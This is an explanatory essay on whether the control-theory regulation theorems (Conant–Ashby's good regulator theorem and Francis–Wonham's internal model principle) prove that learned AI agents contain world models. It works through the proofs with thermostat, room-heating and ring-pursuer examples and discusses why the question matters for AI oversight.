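# Whether control-theory regulation theorems show that learned AI agents contain world models

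## The argument from regulation theorems to world models in AI

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of an environment that a system can use to predict what will happen next, including what its own actions would cause. Engineers deliberately build world models into some AI systems. Many others consist of one large neural network trained to choose good actions, and nobody specified what the network should represent. People who think these systems also contain world models often appeal to two results from control theory.

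Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, published the good regulator theorem in 1970. Their paper's title was "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity on target, as a thermostat does with temperature. In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, by which perfect regulation, under stated conditions, requires a controller to reproduce the dynamics of the outside signals it has to deal with. If even simple regulators need a model, it seems to follow that an AI agent with a much harder job needs one too. Written out, the inference runs:

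1. It is a theorem that every good regulator of a system contains a model of that system.
2. Capable AI agents meet the theorem's conditions.
3. "Model" in the theorem means the same as "model" in the claim that AI agents contain world models.

Therefore, capable AI agents contain world models.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, and each of them can fail separately.

### The control loop

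A thermostat has nearly all the parts that the theorems deal with. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with the setting on its dial, and turns the heating up or down according to the difference. Control theorists call the room and its heater the *plant*, meaning the part of the world that the controller can act on. The thermostat is the *controller*, or regulator, and the gap between setting and reading is the *error*. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the simplest rule of this kind as

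$$u(t) = K\,(r(t) - y(t)),$$

where $r$ is the reference (the setting), $y$ the measured output, $u$ the corrective input to the plant, and $K$ a fixed number, the gain. With a setting of 20 degrees, a reading of 18 and a gain of 500 watts per degree, the heater delivers 1,000 watts. As the room warms, the error shrinks and the heating falls with it. A heater on a timer has no such loop, and if someone opens a window it carries on exactly as before.

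Cold weather draws heat out of the room, and a household schedule may lower the thermostat's setting at night. These outside sources of disturbances and reference signals make up the *exosystem*, which follows its own law whatever the controller does. *Regulation* means bringing the whole system into a set of good states, here the states with no error, and keeping it there.

*The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay for researchers who study agent structure, quotes Cai and Wonham's textbook account of this loop. Cai and Wonham aim to derive from the loop that "the controller incorporates a model of the exosystem". For the thermostat, that would be a model of the weather and the schedule, not of the room. Conant and Ashby used a simpler setup, in which a regulator and a system jointly determine an outcome.

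### The learned agent

Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent to move a web shop's checkout code from one payment provider to another. The agent reads files, edits them, runs the shop's automated tests, reads the failures and edits again, over several hours and hundreds of steps.

The agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. The network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusted, and in ordinary use they stay fixed for the whole job. Its *activations* are the intermediate values it computes afresh as it processes text. Most of what carries over from step to step is memory, which consists of the context window and sometimes a separate store of notes that outlasts it. The context window is a limited stretch of text that holds the instructions, the files the agent has opened, the latest test results and the agent's own notes.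 Ordinary software called the *harness* carries out the network's commands and feeds the results back to it.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) divides a single step of such an agent into three parts. First, a function cuts or summarises the history so far into a context short enough for the network. The network then generates text from that context. Finally, a parser, a small program with fixed rules, extracts the executable command from the text. Only the command reaches the outside world, and the rest of the text may be reasoning or formatting.

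The rule that connects all this to behaviour is the *policy*. In the definition that Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses, a policy maps the history of observations and actions, $h_t$, and a task, $g$, to a probability distribution over the next action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g).$$

A policy describes what an agent would do in each situation. Two networks with quite different internal workings could have the same policy, so a result about policies does not by itself show what is inside a network.

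Wang and colleagues say that coding agents fit the control loop. In their mapping, the plant is the codebase, the regulator is the language model's policy, and the feedback is the list of tests passed and failed. Each edit changes the state of the code, and the policy then picks another edit based on the code, its last edit and the test results. When every test passes, there is no error left that the tests can detect. They add that in practice the loop often stays open because the agent continues with its earlier plan even after the failure report enters its context.

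The mapping is open to dispute. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats the harness as the controller and the language model on its own as open-loop, like the heater on a timer. If a theorem places a model "in the controller", where that model is located depends on whether the controller is the harness or the language model. The mapping also has no place for an exosystem. The obvious candidates are the shop's owner changing the requirements halfway through, colleagues editing the same files, and the payment provider updating its interface, but nothing so far guarantees that these follow their own law, unaffected by what the agent does.

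### The theorems cited as proof

Researchers in several fields have published this inference, and Thobani (2024) collects examples in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. In psychology, Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada relied on the good regulator theorem in 2013 when they wrote that the brain, to regulate its dealings with the environment well, "must build and use a model of that environment". They meant a model that supports prospection, which involves forming expectations and simulating possible futures. Piantadosi relied on the same theorem in 2021 but had a different idea of a model, an isomorphism whose dynamics mirror those of the thing regulated.

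The example closest to AI comes from robotics. In a 2020 paper advising graduate students new to robot learning, Atkeson cited both theorems as showing that learning an optimal policy means learning a model. Training gives an AI agent a policy, so if Atkeson is right, the conclusion about AI requires only the further step from optimal agents to capable ones. Thobani observes that people who invoke the theorems generally ignore whether the controller in their own case is causally cut off from the outside source it is supposed to model.

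The same reasoning appears in current work on AI. Pang and Sayama (2026), in *Business World Model*, propose a simulator of a company's customers, prices and revenue, which language-model agents could consult before they launch a marketing campaign. Their history of world models starts in control theory and cites both theorems. They grant that a regulator need not hold an exact copy of its system, but they consider the theorems "very close" to the modern intuition, which they sum up as "good control requires an internal predictive model that guides the actions of the agents". This is a strong claim, because it requires the model to make predictions and the agent to act on them. Inferring "predicts and guides" from "reproduces the dynamics" requires premise 3.

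*Connecting the good regulator theorem with semantics*, an essay on an AI-safety forum, relies on premise 2 instead. It compares a simple burglar alarm, which responds only to a break in a circuit, with a superintelligent robot devoted to detecting intruders. The robot "must, by the good regulator theorem", be able to model many contingencies, including the ways intruders might try to fool it. The essay assumes without argument that the theorem covers such a robot.

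Conant and Ashby invited this kind of use by concluding in their abstract, quoted in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, that "Making a model is thus necessary." The same essay suggests that their paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says the paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

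Researchers who prove newer theorems about agents tend to cite the older regulation theorems as precursors. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) calls the good regulator theorem the "classical statement" in the study of what a competent agent must have learned about its environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, cites both theorems for the idea that regulation requires modelling, but groups them with other classical results that, by his account, either rest on strong axioms, concern specialised and exactly optimal regulation, or do not show that an agent needs a representation.

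### Why the answer matters

Several proposals for making AI safe require a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, list some uses for one: verifying that a plan is safe, exploring without accidents, predicting how people will respond, and giving an agent usable concepts of harm and deception. But they think agents trained without an explicit model may become more capable faster than anyone can learn accurate models of the complex environments they act in. An agent that already contained such a model would offer a way around this problem, if someone could extract the model. The web shop's owner could then check, before the checkout agent switches providers at noon, what the agent's own model predicts for half-completed orders.

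Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would use a world model as a guardrail. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes it as a system that takes no actions itself and answers questions about the effects of actions that other AI systems recommend. The paper argues that, to veto harmful actions reliably, its model would have to forecast human social life as well as physics. Building such a model from scratch would be an enormous task, so if capable agents already contained models of that scope, those agents would be an obvious place to look for one.

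It would still matter where in the agent the model was. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), current language-model agents often have partial world models spread across prompts, weights, searchable stores of text, tools and controller code. This makes them hard to inspect and update. A proof that the checkout agent contains a model *somewhere* might therefore be of very little use to its overseers.

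The question also matters to people who build agents. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can do without explicit representations. Richens and colleagues set out to test this view with their own theorem. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents have a world model so that they can simulate a potentially destructive action before executing it. If every capable agent already had one, engineers could try to access it and might not need to build another.

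### How the premises divide the work

Premise 1 depends on what the two theorems establish, so the sections on the Conant–Ashby theorem and the internal model principle state each result with its conditions. Three sections then address premise 2, covering whether an agent's surroundings behave like an exosystem, whether open-ended work such as the checkout job has any target to hold, and whether results about a fixed controller apply to one produced by training. The section on what counts as a model addresses premise 3.

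Learned AI agents could contain world models even if this argument fails. Later sections examine newer theorems that assume competence at many goals or in many environments, the evidence from inside trained networks, and the assumptions a theorem would need to show that an agent has a structured world model.

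## What the Conant–Ashby theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, illustrate their setting with an airport. The positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks are the state of the system, $S$. What the control tower does is the regulator's response, $R$. The two together determine an outcome, $Z$, through a fixed rule $\psi$:

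$$Z = \psi(R, S).$$

The system's state is random, with fixed probabilities $p(S)$. A regulator is just a set of conditional probabilities, $p(R \mid S)$, which give the chance of each response in each state. The theorem describes the best $p(R \mid S)$ for a given $\psi$ and $p(S)$.

Conant and Ashby begin with a natural definition of "good". Some outcomes form a good set, $G$, and a good regulator always brings about one of them. A hunter is a good regulator in this sense if the shot hits the pheasant whatever the bird's angle and whatever the wind. But their proof never uses $G$. It uses the entropy of the outcome, which measures how spread out the possible outcomes are:

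$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\,\log_2 p(z_k).$$

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and two outcomes with chances of 5/6 and 1/6 have 0.65 bits. An *optimal* regulator makes $H(Z)$ as small as possible. Conant and Ashby prefer entropy because it applies even to outcomes with no numerical scale, such as the species of fish that a trawler catches.

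### The proof

Suppose a building manager checks the weather each morning and chooses one setting for the day. The outside temperature is 10, 20 or 30 degrees Celsius, each on a third of days. The heater adds 10 degrees to the room. The air conditioner cools a hot room to 20 degrees and otherwise has no effect. The table gives the resulting room temperature. Its structure follows an example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

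| Weather ($S$) | Heater | Nothing | Air conditioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (10°) | 20° | 10° | 10° |
| Mild (20°) | 30° | 20° | 20° |
| Hot (30°) | 40° | 30° | 20° |

Suppose the manager runs the heater on cold days and the air conditioner on hot days, and on mild days tosses a coin to decide whether to run the heater. The room is then at 20 degrees on 5/6 of days and at 30 degrees on 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. This policy is not optimal, because leaving the heater off on mild days would keep the room at 20 degrees every day, with an entropy of 0.

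The same reasoning works in general. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes produces outcome $z_a$ and sometimes $z_b$, and that $z_a$ is at least as likely overall, so $p_a \ge p_b$. Now shift a small probability $\delta$ from the response that leads to $z_b$ to the one that leads to $z_a$. The entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\delta} = \log_2 \frac{p_b - \delta}{p_a + \delta},$$

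which is negative, because the top of the fraction is smaller than the bottom. The shift therefore lowers the entropy, and the regulator was not optimal to begin with. So in any one state, all the responses that an optimal regulator ever uses must lead to the same outcome. This is Conant and Ashby's lemma, and it does most of the work.

An optimal regulator can still respond randomly. On mild days, doing nothing and running the air conditioner both leave the room at 20 degrees. A manager who tosses a coin to choose between them on those days still has 20 degrees every day, so this regulator is optimal, but its response is not a function of the weather. The manager could always choose the same one of the two without changing any outcome. If we remove the randomness like this for every state, we get an optimal regulator with exactly one response per state, which is a mapping $h: S \to R$. Conant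 and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and their theorem is that its responses are a deterministic function of the system's state.

The result depends heavily on the word "simplest", which Thobani spells out as minimising $H(R \mid S)$, the uncertainty that remains about the response once we know the state. That quantity is zero exactly when the response is a function of the state, so the definition of "simplest" nearly contains the conclusion. The lemma adds that a regulator can give up randomness without performing worse. Thobani also doubts that a regulator without noise is the simplest to design, since it could take more work than a slightly noisy one.

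### Responses that ignore the system

The mapping $h$ can discard information. The table allows two optimal deterministic regulators, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. One runs the heater on cold days, does nothing on mild days and runs the air conditioner on hot days, so an observer can work out the weather from its response. The other runs the air conditioner on both mild and hot days, so its response does not distinguish them.

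Replacing the air conditioner with a reversible unit that heats or cools any room to 20° changes only the table's entry for cold days, from 10° to 20°. The manager can then leave the unit on all year without checking the weather. A constant response is still a function of $S$, so by the theorem's standard the manager's behaviour is a model of the weather.

Thobani makes the same point with a golf putt. The system's state is the location of the hole, the response is the angle of the putter, anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees, and the outcome is whether the ball goes in. The ground slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. One of the simplest optimal regulators always keeps the putter at 63 degrees. This constant angle is trivially a function of the hole's location, but Thobani sees no interesting sense in which the regulator models that location.

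One could object that the putt needs no regulating. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, counts a regulator as good only if the outcomes are simpler with it than without it. This criterion would rule out the putter, but not leaving the reversible unit on all year, because the room would follow the weather if the unit were off. The unit's own controls do respond to the temperature, but in the table they are part of the system, not the regulator.

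Conant and Ashby describe the relation between regulator and system as an isomorphism, which normally means a one-to-one match that preserves structure. They require a one-to-one mapping when they introduce the term for mathematical groups, but for the theorem they require only that some mapping $h$ exists. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a 2022 essay, points out that a constant function would then be "isomorphic" to every function. It also objects that a regulator may not need the system's state to calculate its response, even if the response can be calculated from that state. The manager with the reversible unit could calculate the right setting from the weather report, but does not need the report.

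### When low entropy is a bad result

Dropping the good set $G$ means that a regulator can produce outcomes with very low entropy and still be useless. *A Straightforward Explanation* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that almost always brings the room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, about 177 degrees Celsius.

Thobani reports a reviewer's reply that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part of regulation is keeping the outcome within a narrow range, and that people can choose where that range should be. This answers Scholten's example well if the thermostat has a dial that someone can turn down.

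Low entropy is a worse measure of good regulation when making outcomes more consistent also makes them less desirable. Suppose a building's air conditioner breaks down in a climate where 60% of days are hot, 30% mild and 10% cold. A sensible manager would run the heater only on cold days. The room would be at 20 degrees on 40% of days and at 30 degrees on the rest, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. A manager who also ran the heater on mild days would have 30 degrees on 90% of days, and an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The second manager does better by the theorem's criterion, despite making mild days as uncomfortable as hot ones. If we classify outcomes only as comfortable or uncomfortable, a manager can even reach an entropy of 0 by making the room uncomfortable every day.

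The example also shows that the best mapping depends on how common each state is. If the figures for hot and cold days were swapped, the sensible manager would have the lower entropy. Conant and Ashby note that if $p(S)$ changes slowly, the theorem still holds over any period in which $p(S)$ is roughly constant, but $h$ changes as $p(S)$ does.

This part of the theorem is easy to repair. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility, so the regulator aims for the outcomes that someone values most. The manager can then consider each kind of day separately and would leave the heater off on mild days. An optimal regulator would randomize only between equally good responses, so there is still an optimal regulator whose response is a function of the state. The change fixes the definition of "good" but leaves the theorem's notion of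 a model as weak as before.

### What the setting leaves out

Conant and Ashby's regulator, $p(R \mid S)$, is a rule for acting, like a learned agent's policy, but it depends on the regulated system's true state rather than a history of observations, and it has no task. Like a policy, it doesn't specify the internal workings of whatever follows it.

The checkout agent never sees the full state of its surroundings. Wentworth points out that Conant and Ashby first draw a diagram in which the regulator gets its information from the source of the disturbances, but then prove the theorem as if the regulator could respond to $S$ directly. A regulator that receives $S$ could copy it to its output and would count as a model.

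Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby intended a better version, in which the regulator receives other data from which it could work out $S$. The proof still works, and its conclusion is more substantial. If the manager's weather reports arrive sometimes in Celsius and sometimes in Fahrenheit, the simplest optimal regulator must respond to "20°C" and "68°F" in the same way, as if it had first converted both into a temperature. But a list with a separate entry for each possible report would give the same responses without converting anything, so even this version does not show that the regulator reconstructs the state internally. Wentworth then proves a different theorem, with added conditions under which the regulator must do so.

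The setting also has no sequence of steps, only one state, one response and one outcome. Conant and Ashby say that it can cover regulation with memory if the variables include earlier events, so we could treat the whole checkout job, several hours long, as a single response to a single state. The theorem would then relate the complete job to the complete state. But $S$ has no dynamics in the proof, so the theorem would not imply that the agent keeps track of the code from one edit to the next or predicts what an edit will do.

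The theorem also considers a regulator with only one goal. Even if its responses are perfect for that goal, they may contain no information about features of the system that matter only for other goals.

The theorem also doesn't cover learning, because the proof starts with a regulator that is already optimal. The lemma applies only at the exact minimum, which trained agents rarely reach. A regulator that misses it by a hundredth of a bit may still randomise between responses with different outcomes. Later work relaxes some of the other restrictions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, for instance, allows the outcome to be partly random even when the state and the response are known.

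Conant and Ashby concentrate on regulators that respond to the causes of error, though they think the theorem also covers regulators that respond to the error itself. The building manager responds to the weather before it affects the room, whereas a thermostat responds only once the room is too cold. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some error has to occur before the regulator can respond, so the entropy can never reach zero. A cow uses both kinds. Its brain raises heat production when its blood cools, but nerves in its skin normally detect cold air first, and the cow starts to warm itself before its blood temperature drops. The internal model principle concerns controllers that work from the error.

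### From the theorem to the title

In Thobani's summary, the proof establishes that if a good regulator exists, then *some* good regulator is a deterministic function of the system. The paper's title is broader, covering *every* good regulator, and the manager who tosses a coin on mild days is a counterexample to it. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases in their comments on the theorem, where they write that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" (the systems being regulated) and add that the exceptions are all unnecessarily complex.

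Other researchers have noticed the gap. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck when he tried to read Conant and Ashby's paper, and he published his own guess at its core. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit Baez and Wentworth with pointing out that the paper does not show what its title claims. They add that artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, and they prove their own theorem using a different notion of model.

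In discussing the theorem, Conant and Ashby go further than their title. They write that successful regulation implies that someone must have built a model, or that one "simply developed as the regulator was improved". People now say something very similar about AI agents and training. Conant and Ashby also conclude that there can "no longer be question" about whether the brain models its environment. But the proof compares probability distributions over responses, and no step in it concerns how a regulator came about or what it contains.

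Conant and Ashby saw that their definition of a model might look too convenient. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map that shows only the connections, and found no natural boundary to what counts as a model. They admitted that it might seem possible to make almost any claim true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions, but argued that the relation in the theorem was still worth singling out. That may be so, but readers who take "model" in its ordinary sense will read much more into the title than the theorem supports.

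Conant and Ashby therefore did not prove premise 1 of the argument about AI, that every good regulator contains a model of its system. If we replace that premise with the theorem they did prove, and suppose that AI agents meet its conditions, it follows that there is an optimal agent whose actions are a function of the state of its environment. An agent that always took the same action would fit this description, if that action always worked.

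People still cite the paper's title as if it were the result. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects an argument from the theorem to machine consciousness, but accepts "entirely" that regulation requires internal models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the theorem for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it manipulates. It adds that the model must capture every feature necessary for control, which may include spatial, temporal and social structures and their dynamics. That does not follow from the theorem, which is about a single response to a state the regulator can already see, though it may well be true of an agent that has to manage a complicated environment over time.

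## What the internal model principle proves

Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, the internal model principle is about a controller that runs on indefinitely, like a room's heating system during a long cold spell. Let $y$ be the room's temperature minus its setting, $u$ the controller's signal to the heater and $d$ the effect of the weather. With time in hours, suppose that the room obeys

$$y' = -y + bu + d,$$

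where $y'$ is the rate at which $y$ changes and $b$ is the strength of the heater. If $d = -10$ and the heater is off, the temperature settles 10 degrees below the setting, because $y'$ is zero there. The engineer designing the controller believes that $b = 1$, but the heater is old and the true value may be 0.9.

### Three controllers for one room

Under the thermostat's proportional rule, which here is $u = -Ky$, the temperature settles at

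$$y = \frac{d}{1 + bK}.$$

With $b = 1$ and $K = 99$, the remaining error is 1% of $d$, or a tenth of a degree. A higher gain reduces the error but never removes it, because the heater runs only while there is an error. A higher gain also amplifies noise. At $K = 99$, a fluctuation of a tenth of a degree in the sensor's reading changes the heater's signal by 9.9, almost as much as the cold spell requires.

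Another design, called feedforward, measures the weather and cancels its effect with $u = -d$. If $b$ is exactly 1, the error goes to zero. If $b$ is 0.9, the heater supplies nine tenths of the necessary heat and the room settles one degree too cold, which is 10% of $d$. The design also requires a sensor for everything that might disturb the room. Isidori and Marconi (2008), in *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, call such direct access to outside signals "extremely optimistic".

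An integrator keeps a running total of the error, $x$, and the controller heats in proportion to that total:

$$x' = y, \qquad u = -kx.$$

The total stops changing only when $y = 0$, so if the system comes to rest, it has no error. This holds for every constant $d$, and the engineer doesn't need to know $d$ or the exact value of $b$. With $k = 1$, the total settles at $-10$ if $b = 1$ and at $-11.1$ if $b = 0.9$, so the weaker heater gets a stronger signal. The only requirement is that the loop be stable, meaning that deviations die out over time. Here it is stable whenever $b$ and $k$ are positive. If someone wired the unit backwards, so that it cooled the room when it should heat it, $b$ would be negative and the temperature would keep moving away from the setting.

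The table gives the error that remains once the room has settled.

| Controller | Rule | Error if $b = 1$ | Error if $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $u = -99y$ | 0.10° | 0.11° |
| Feedforward | $u = -d$ | 0° | 1° |
| Integral | $x' = y,\; u = -x$ | 0° | 0° |

Engineers have long used integrators in this way. The integrator is the "I" in PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) traces the theory behind it to work at Bell Telephone Laboratories by the 1930s.

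All constant signals obey the law $w' = 0$. When the error is zero, the integrator's running total obeys the same law, $x' = 0$, and in this sense the integrator is an internal model of constant signals. Its value can differ from the signal's. The engineer never has to put the number $-10$ into it, and nobody could work out the weather from the running total without also knowing $b$ and $k$.

### A disturbance that varies

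Outdoor temperatures also rise and fall over the day. If $d$ follows a sine wave with a period of 24 hours, the integrator with $b = k = 1$ leaves an error that swings by 27% as much as $d$ does. Removing it takes an oscillator. A sine wave of angular frequency $\omega$ is one half of a pair that obeys

$$w_1' = \omega w_2, \qquad w_2' = -\omega w_1,$$

and a controller that cancels it needs a pair of its own:

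$$x_1' = \omega x_2 + y, \qquad x_2' = -\omega x_1, \qquad u = -kx_1.$$

When $y = 0$, the two pairs of equations are the same. The oscillator then keeps swinging with no input, and earlier errors have set its amplitude and timing to cancel the weather. This works for a daily swing of any size, starting at any hour, with a heater of any positive strength.

The oscillator's frequency must match the disturbance's. With the same settings, a disturbance that repeats every 12 hours leaves an error of 44%. The oscillator does nothing against steady cold, since it can come to rest only with $x_1 = 0$, which turns the heater off. A room exposed to both steady cold and a daily cycle needs both the integrator and the oscillator.

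### The theorem for linear systems

Francis and Wonham showed that no other design can avoid this. Their theorem covers linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables, as in the equation for the room. The exosystem is

$$w' = Sw,$$

where $w$ lists the current values that determine the outside signals and the matrix $S$ is their law. For constant signals $S$ is zero, and for the daily cycle it is

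$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \omega \\ -\omega & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The engineer knows $S$ but not the starting value of $w$, and so does not know how cold the nights will be. Isidori and Marconi present this as a middle course between knowing $w$ at every moment, which would be unrealistic, and knowing nothing about it, in which case a controller could at best keep the error within some bound.

Suppose a controller brings the error to zero for every starting value of $w$, and would still do so after any small change in the plant's parameters, such as the strength of the heater. Francis and Wonham proved in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) that such a controller must use feedback of the quantity it regulates and must contain a "suitably reduplicated model" of the law behind the outside signals. Their better-known paper, *The internal model principle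 of control theory*, followed in 1976.

"Suitably reduplicated" means one copy of the law for each quantity that the controller regulates. In a building with three rooms and a heater in each, a single integrator could drive all three heaters in fixed proportions that are exactly right for the building as the engineer knows it. But if one heater weakens, the three signals have to change relative to one another, which three integrators can do and a single one cannot.

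The requirement is also sufficient. *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015) gives a modern form, in which a controller that stabilises the loop regulates robustly if and only if it contains one copy of the exosystem per regulated output. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) adds that the controller needs to model only signals that persist, so it needs no model of a cold snap that fades by itself. The proof uses only reference signals, so a controller needs the model even if it only has to follow a setting and nothing ever disturbs the plant.

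### The role of robustness

The theorem would be false if it did not require regulation to survive changes in the plant. A feedforward controller that measures the weather and is based on a perfect model of the heater leaves no error, but it contains no model of how the weather changes. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case, a system whose output stays at the desired value whatever its input. That system regulates perfectly, though nothing inside it could generate the input.

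Robustness also determines how many copies the controller needs. According to Laakkonen and Paunonen (2016), in *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain*, any controller that regulates by feedback contains one copy of the exosystem, and it takes tolerance of every small change in the plant to force one copy per output. They then ask what happens if the controller has to tolerate only a restricted class $\mathcal{O}$ of plants. For plants with as many inputs as outputs and a reference signal with amplitude $a$ at frequency $\omega$, the minimum number of copies is typically

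$$\sigma = \dim \operatorname{span}\{\tilde P(i\omega)^{-1}a : \tilde P \in \mathcal{O}\}.$$

Here $\tilde P(i\omega)^{-1}a$ is the input that makes the plant $\tilde P$ produce the reference signal, and $\sigma$ is the number of independent directions among these inputs. For the three-room building, a controller that has to handle only the original plant and one known failure needs at most two copies. Laakkonen and Paunonen apply the method to a laboratory process with five water tanks, where the uncertainty comes from the valve positions. The amount of model that the theorem requires therefore depends on the range of changes the controller must handle, so a complicated plant that never changes requires less than a simple one that might change in any way.

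This robustness holds only if the exosystem's law stays the same, as Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020) emphasise in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*. A controller with a 24-hour oscillator tolerates an ageing heater but not a disturbance with a new period. Control theorists treat changes in the disturbance's period as a separate problem, adaptive regulation.

Perfect regulation also requires the controller's own parameters to be exact, since a slightly imperfect copy leaves a small error. If the integrator leaks slightly, so that $x' = y - 0.01x$, the room settles with an error of about 1% of $d$, which is no better than the thermostat with a gain of 99.

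In Isidori and Marconi's version of the principle for nonlinear plants, the controller must be able to generate the input that holds the error at zero, even with no error to drive it. That input depends on the plant as well as the exosystem. Suppose a room loses heat in proportion to the square of a signal that follows a 24-hour sine wave. The square of a sine wave is a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency, so the heater has to counter a steady loss and a 12-hour cycle. The 24-hour oscillator described above would produce neither.

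For some nonlinear problems, the theorem's premise cannot be met. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi prove by counterexample that if the plant may change by any small continuous distortion, there are cases where no smooth controller of finite size can keep the error at exactly zero. Roughly, this is because a distortion can add more new frequencies than any finite controller can generate. The three conclude that engineers who want robustness should aim for approximate regulation. The exact theorem does not cover controllers that regulate only approximately, so it implies nothing about what they contain.

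### Wonham's version for plain sets

The argument extends beyond linear equations. In *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, Wonham (1976) gave a version for abstract automata, systems that move from state to state in discrete steps, and his 2018 note restates it using only sets and functions. He asserts in the note that error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model, and that robust perfect regulation implies both error feedback and an internal model.

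Let $X$ be the set of states of the whole system, which consists of an exosystem, a controller and a plant. The function $\alpha$ maps each state to the next state, and $\gamma$ maps each state to the controller's part of it. The target set $K$ contains the states with no error. The exosystem evolves by its own law. The set $\tilde X_E \subseteq X$ contains one state for each exosystem state and forms a faithful copy of the exosystem's behaviour. Wonham assumes four conditions.

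- *Internal stability*: from any starting state, the whole system reaches $\tilde X_E$ after finitely many steps and stays there.
- *Perfect regulation*: every state in $\tilde X_E$ is a target state, so $\tilde X_E \subseteq K$.
- *Error feedback*: on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. If $x$ and $z$ are in $K$ and $\gamma(x) = \gamma(z)$, then $\gamma(\alpha(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(z))$.
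- *Detectability*: two different states in $\tilde X_E$ eventually lead to different controller states.

Internal stability means that the exosystem eventually determines everything else. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to an attentive but passive audience. Error feedback formalises the idea that the controller receives outside input only when something is wrong. The integrator fits this description because the error is the only outside input in its equation.

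Three conclusions follow.

1. On target, the controller has a law of its own. There is exactly one function $\alpha_C$ on controller states such that $\alpha_C(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x))$ for every $x$ in $K$.
2. This law reproduces the exosystem's. For states in $\tilde X_E$, letting the whole system take a step and then looking at the controller gives the same result as looking at the controller and then applying $\alpha_C$.
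3. The copy is faithful. Different states in $\tilde X_E$ always come with different controller states.

Wonham considers only controller states that occur on target. For such a state $c$, the proof defines $\alpha_C(c)$ by taking any target state $x$ with $\gamma(x) = c$, letting the whole system take one step, and reading off the controller's new state. Several target states may share the controller state $c$, but by error feedback they all lead to the same new controller state. The second conclusion is the same equation, which applies in $\tilde X_E$ because perfect regulation places that set inside $K$.

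For the third conclusion, suppose two different states in $\tilde X_E$ had the same controller state. By the second conclusion, the controller's later states come from applying $\alpha_C$ repeatedly to that state, so the controller would follow the same path from both. The two states would then never lead to different controller states, which contradicts detectability.

A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle* objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The essay's author largely agreed, but replied that Wonham's real claim is that working controllers naturally meet the theorem's conditions. Once we grant error feedback and detectability, little seems to remain to prove, so how much we can learn from the theorem about a given system depends on how well we can show that the system meets those conditions.

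*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows what each condition contributes. If the controller succeeds and follows its own law on target, it models the *whole* settled system, including the plant and itself. To conclude that it models the exosystem, we also need to assume that each exosystem state occurs in only one settled state of the whole system, which in Wonham's version is part of internal stability. The assumption would fail if, for example, a fan in the room could be either on or off in the same weather. Baltieri and colleagues consider it strong and hard to motivate.

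### A pursuer on a ring

A small example meets all four conditions. Take a ring of 12 squares, numbered 0 to 11. A target moves one square clockwise at every step. A pursuer moves one square clockwise if it is on the target's square, and otherwise waits. If $i$ is the target's position and $j$ the pursuer's, then

$$\alpha(i,j) = \begin{cases} (i+1,\; j+1) & \text{if } i = j,\\ (i+1,\; j) & \text{if } i \neq j,\end{cases}$$

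where 0 follows 11. With the target on square 3 and the pursuer on square 7, the system passes through (4,7), (5,7), (6,7) and (7,7), and then continues with (8,8), (9,9) and so on.

The exosystem is the target, the controller's state is the pursuer's position, and $K$ consists of the 12 states in which the two positions are equal. From any starting state, the target reaches the pursuer within 11 steps and they never separate, so internal stability and perfect regulation hold, with $\tilde X_E = K$. In $K$, the pursuer's position determines its next position, so the error feedback condition holds. Different states in $K$ have different pursuer positions from the start, which is more than detectability requires.

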